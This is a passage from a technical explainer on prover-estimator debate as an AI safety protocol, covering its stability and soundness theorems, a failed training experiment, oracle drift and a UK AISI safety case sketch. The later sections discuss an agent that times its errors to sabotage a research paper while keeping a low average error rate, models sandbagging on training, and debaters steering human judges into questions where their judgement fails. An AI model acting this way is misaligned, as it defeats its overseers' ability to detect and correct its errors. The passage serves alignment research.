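In the last step, the prover gives its evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so, like the forgetful prover in a refereed game, it cannot fit the evidence to what it said before.

In the factoring example, the estimator knows that x is not prime, so it gives the claim that x is prime a probability of 0. It also knows that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. If all ten are equally likely, it gives the first "no factor here" claim a probability of 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first draw was "true", and so on. The draws then always include exactly one false claim, which agrees with the estimator's probability of 0 for x being prime, so the prover wins nothing.

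Each interval has an overall probability of 0.9 of containing no factor. A prover that picks an interval and calls 0.9 too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing either. It also misses the opening reward. A prover that truthfully says x is not prime gets that reward and can support its answer with the steps of the Miller–Rabin test.

### Stability

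A dishonest estimator might hide a large error about a claim by making a tiny error about each of its subclaims. The honest prover therefore needs a rule M that does not magnify small errors too much. M is ρ-stable at a claim if, for every ε, M gives the wrong outcome with probability at most ρε whenever the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the correct answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of M, a standard measure in the theory of yes-or-no functions. For nine subclaims, it works out as follows:

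| Rule M | Correct answers | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must be true | All nine are true | 9 |
| Majority | All nine agree | 1.8 |
| Majority | Five against four | 5 |

The middle row also shows why the definition needed correcting. Suppose the estimator is wrong about each of nine agreeing subclaims with probability 0.1. If its errors are independent, it gets the majority wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But it could instead be wrong about five randomly chosen subclaims at once, with probability 0.18. It would then get the majority wrong 18 per cent of the time, while still being wrong about each subclaim only 10 per cent of the time. The earlier preprint ruled out such correlated errors by limiting the error in each probability given the draws so far, but the revised definition allows for them.

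The rising stakes cancel the growth in errors. Take ρ = 4 and d = 3, so that the opening reward is 1/256 and the later stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The honest prover always names the direction of the truth and picks the subclaim with the largest error. Let e₄ be the error in the estimator's opening probability, and e₃, e₂ and e₁ the largest errors in the three rounds of subclaims. Compared with an honest estimator, a dishonest one gains at most

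e₄/256 + (4e₃ − e₄)/64 + (4e₂ − e₃)/16 + (4e₁ − e₂)/4 − e₁ = −3e₄/256.

In each bracket, the first term is the most the estimator can hide among the subclaims under stability, and the second is the penalty for contradicting its earlier estimate. Everything cancels except a loss, so the estimator doesn't gain by lying, and the honest prover always gets at least 1/256 on average.

### Theorem 6.1

The theorem covers questions from a fixed distribution μ. Completeness has two conditions. Some available prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the decomposition must be ρ-stable. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of the questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least

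1/ρ^(d+1),

however powerful the estimator is.

Soundness needs neither condition. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

For a question of length n, the estimator is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that can consult the prover's strategy at any gate. A prover that always lies can therefore earn at most η, even if its arguments are obfuscated and unstable. A correct argument may also fail if it is unstable, so the protocol is safe but not useful for such questions. Voting over many pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol does not check.

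The work required depends heavily on ρ. To separate honest from dishonest provers, η must be smaller than the honest payoff, so 1/η² grows like ρ^(2d). A complete search of the argument tree covers q^d final questions, so by this bound the estimator saves work in deep debates only if ρ² is less than q. A majority of nine agreeing subclaims meets that condition, since 1.8² is 3.24, but a claim that needs all nine to be true does not. The factor 2^(3q) is about 134 million for q = 9, which is why the theorem treats q as a small constant.

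### Learning that happens only in the proof

The estimator does not have to know the true answers. It is enough that the prover can't tell the estimates from the truth, a property that Dwork and others named outcome indistinguishability in 2021. Let g(x) be the true answers to the q subclaims, and let h(x) be the estimator's probabilities for all 2^q possible combinations of answers. A test f takes the question, one combination and the estimates, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test the prover could run,

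|average of f on answers from g − average of f on answers drawn from h| < δ,

where the averages are over questions from μ.

The proof constructs such estimates step by step:

1. Give all 2^q combinations the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose two averages differ by at least δ, and stop if there is none.
3. Shift the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, turn them back into valid probabilities, and return to step 2.

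This procedure is online gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm whose average regret against any fixed target shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. If the target is the truth, its loss is zero, because no test can distinguish the truth from itself, so the average difference over T steps is at most 3√(2^q/T). Each step happens only when some test shows a difference of at least δ, so there are at most 9 · 2^q/δ² steps. For q = 4 and δ = 0.01, that is 1.44 million. The finished estimator is a circuit that repeats these corrections for any new question, and setting δ = η/(2d + 1) in every round gives the circuit size in the theorem.

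The learning never takes place, because Step 2 needs the true answers, which might take exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the algorithm "cannot be run". The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists but does not give a practical way to train one.

This construction is also why the prover must commit first. The tests depend on the prover's strategy, and the finished circuit calls that strategy, so the estimator can only be built once the prover is fixed. Estimates that fool one prover may not fool another that knows which interval contains the factor. An honest prover is not disadvantaged by going first, because its guarantee holds against every estimator. Theorem 6.2 therefore concerns Stackelberg equilibria with the prover as leader. If the decomposition meets both conditions on nearly all questions, the prover in any such approximate equilibrium answers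 almost all of them correctly.

In training, this order means updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with a prover and an estimator that both started as the same one-billion-parameter language model. The two debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, and larger models acted as the oracle. The estimator was trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

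Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent, the prover's behaviour barely changed, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters had similar problems. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, though they do not consider the theory refuted. The experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, because the models were weak, the debates were shallow and the oracle's rewards were noisy. It also did not test obfuscated arguments.

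### What has to stay fixed

The theorem assumes that the question distribution, the oracle and the payoff rule never change. Indistinguishability holds only on average over the distribution, so the difference can stay below 0.001 even if the estimator is completely wrong about one question in 2,000. If such questions later made up a tenth of the debates, a prover could exploit them regularly.

The cancellation above depends on the exact stakes in the payoff rule. If the organiser halved the last stake from 1 to 1/2, a dishonest estimator could gain up to 1/8, which is 32 times the honest prover's guaranteed payoff.

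The oracle is the part of the model that stands for the human judge. The following estimate of how much it can drift is not a published result. Suppose that the oracle's answer to the last question differs, with probability δ, from the answer that originally counted as correct. If the correct answer is yes and an honest estimator gives it a probability of 1, the honest prover used to break even in the last step. Now it loses δ on average. The last stake is 1, so the whole loss carries over to the total, and the guaranteed payoff becomes

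1/ρ^(d+1) − δ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a drift of 1/256, or about 0.004, reduces the payoff to zero. Random slips have the same effect as drift, because an answer that should be certain can only move in one direction.

A prover that knows a limit on the drift can protect itself better by calling an estimate "about right" when the error is small. If it does this for errors up to δ at the last step and up to 4δ, 16δ and 64δ in the rounds before it, it loses at most δ/4 to a dishonest estimator. The tolerable drift then rises to 1/64, or about 0.016.

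Drift can also help a lying prover. If the prover predicts the changed answers and the estimator does not, the prover can gain up to δ in the last step. With the original strategy, an honest prover may then earn as little as 1/256 − δ, while a lying one may earn δ + η, so the incentive to be honest can disappear at a drift of about 1/512, or 0.002.

These limits apply to the question the debate reaches, and an average over all questions is not enough. Suppose the oracle has changed its answer to just one possible final question, and the estimator knows which. The estimator can give slightly wrong probabilities to the subclaims that lead to that question and correct ones to all the others. The honest prover follows the largest error, reaches that question and loses almost the full stake of 1.

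### Could the estimator follow a drifting oracle?

In principle it could, since the bound on the estimator's size does not depend on which oracle the protocol uses. If the oracle changes and then stays fixed, an estimator within the same bound exists for the new oracle.

Finding that estimator is harder. Each debate reveals only one answer from the oracle, so at a drift of 1/256 the estimator would see one changed answer in 256 debates on average. It would have to detect the change from a few such answers, before the prover did. The condition on the order of commitment therefore becomes a requirement that the estimator adapt faster than both the prover and the oracle.

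Even after a perfect adjustment, the estimator would be matching the answers that follow from the new oracle, which changes what the debate decides. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a drift of δ in the final answers can become 64δ in the answer to the original question. A drift of 1/256 could therefore change that answer with probability 1/4, and under the soundness guarantee, the prover would then be rewarded for agreeing with the new answer.

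### Continued training in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on prover-estimator debate. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

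The argument's four main claims are that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, that in any such equilibrium the agent errs in at most a small fraction ε of cases, that the error rate stays below ε during deployment, and that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Continued online training supports the third claim. Debates evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and the company regularly retrains the models with the same reward rule. If the questions change or the agent starts to behave differently, training should correct it before many errors accumulate. UK AISI restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions between updates can do only limited damage. It also requires evidence that the models are not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how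 to get robust evidence of this.

A limit on the error rate, like a mistake bound, does not restrict when errors occur. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, errs in 1 per cent of them on average and needs 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper. If its errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. An agent that chose when to err could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others, at the same average rate. UK AISI treats every error as the worst possible one, and its proposed calculation uses a probability distribution over error rates. For an agent that times its errors, that distribution would have to describe the rate in each run separately.

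The judge in the safety case is a model that simulates human judgement. The case assumes that the model has limited systematic error compared with the people it imitates, and that those people have limited systematic error compared with the truth. UK AISI suggests testing human judgement on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, but warns that the results may not carry over to other questions. It expects random errors to average out during training.

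Both limits have to hold throughout deployment, but the evidence for the third claim concerns the debaters' training, such as whether updates come often enough. Retraining under the same reward rule fits the debaters to whatever the simulated judge now rewards. If the simulation stays fixed while human standards or the questions change, the debaters can remain at equilibrium while giving more wrong answers.

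Irving treats human bias as a problem that arises before the debate protocol. The full computation, in which people judge every branch of the argument, must first give safe answers even if slightly perturbed, and systematic human error can prevent this. Only if that condition holds does it matter whether debate training reproduces one of those answers. A better protocol may make up for only some kinds of human error.

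In a comment on the safety case, Wei Dai worries that the debaters could gradually or suddenly push the simulated or real humans into unfamiliar questions where their judgement fails. Someone replied that the plan is to keep the questions similar during deployment, and that the simulated judges could also train online. Online training would turn the fixed oracle into a learner that needs fresh human answers. After each update, the estimator would have to adapt before the prover could exploit the difference.
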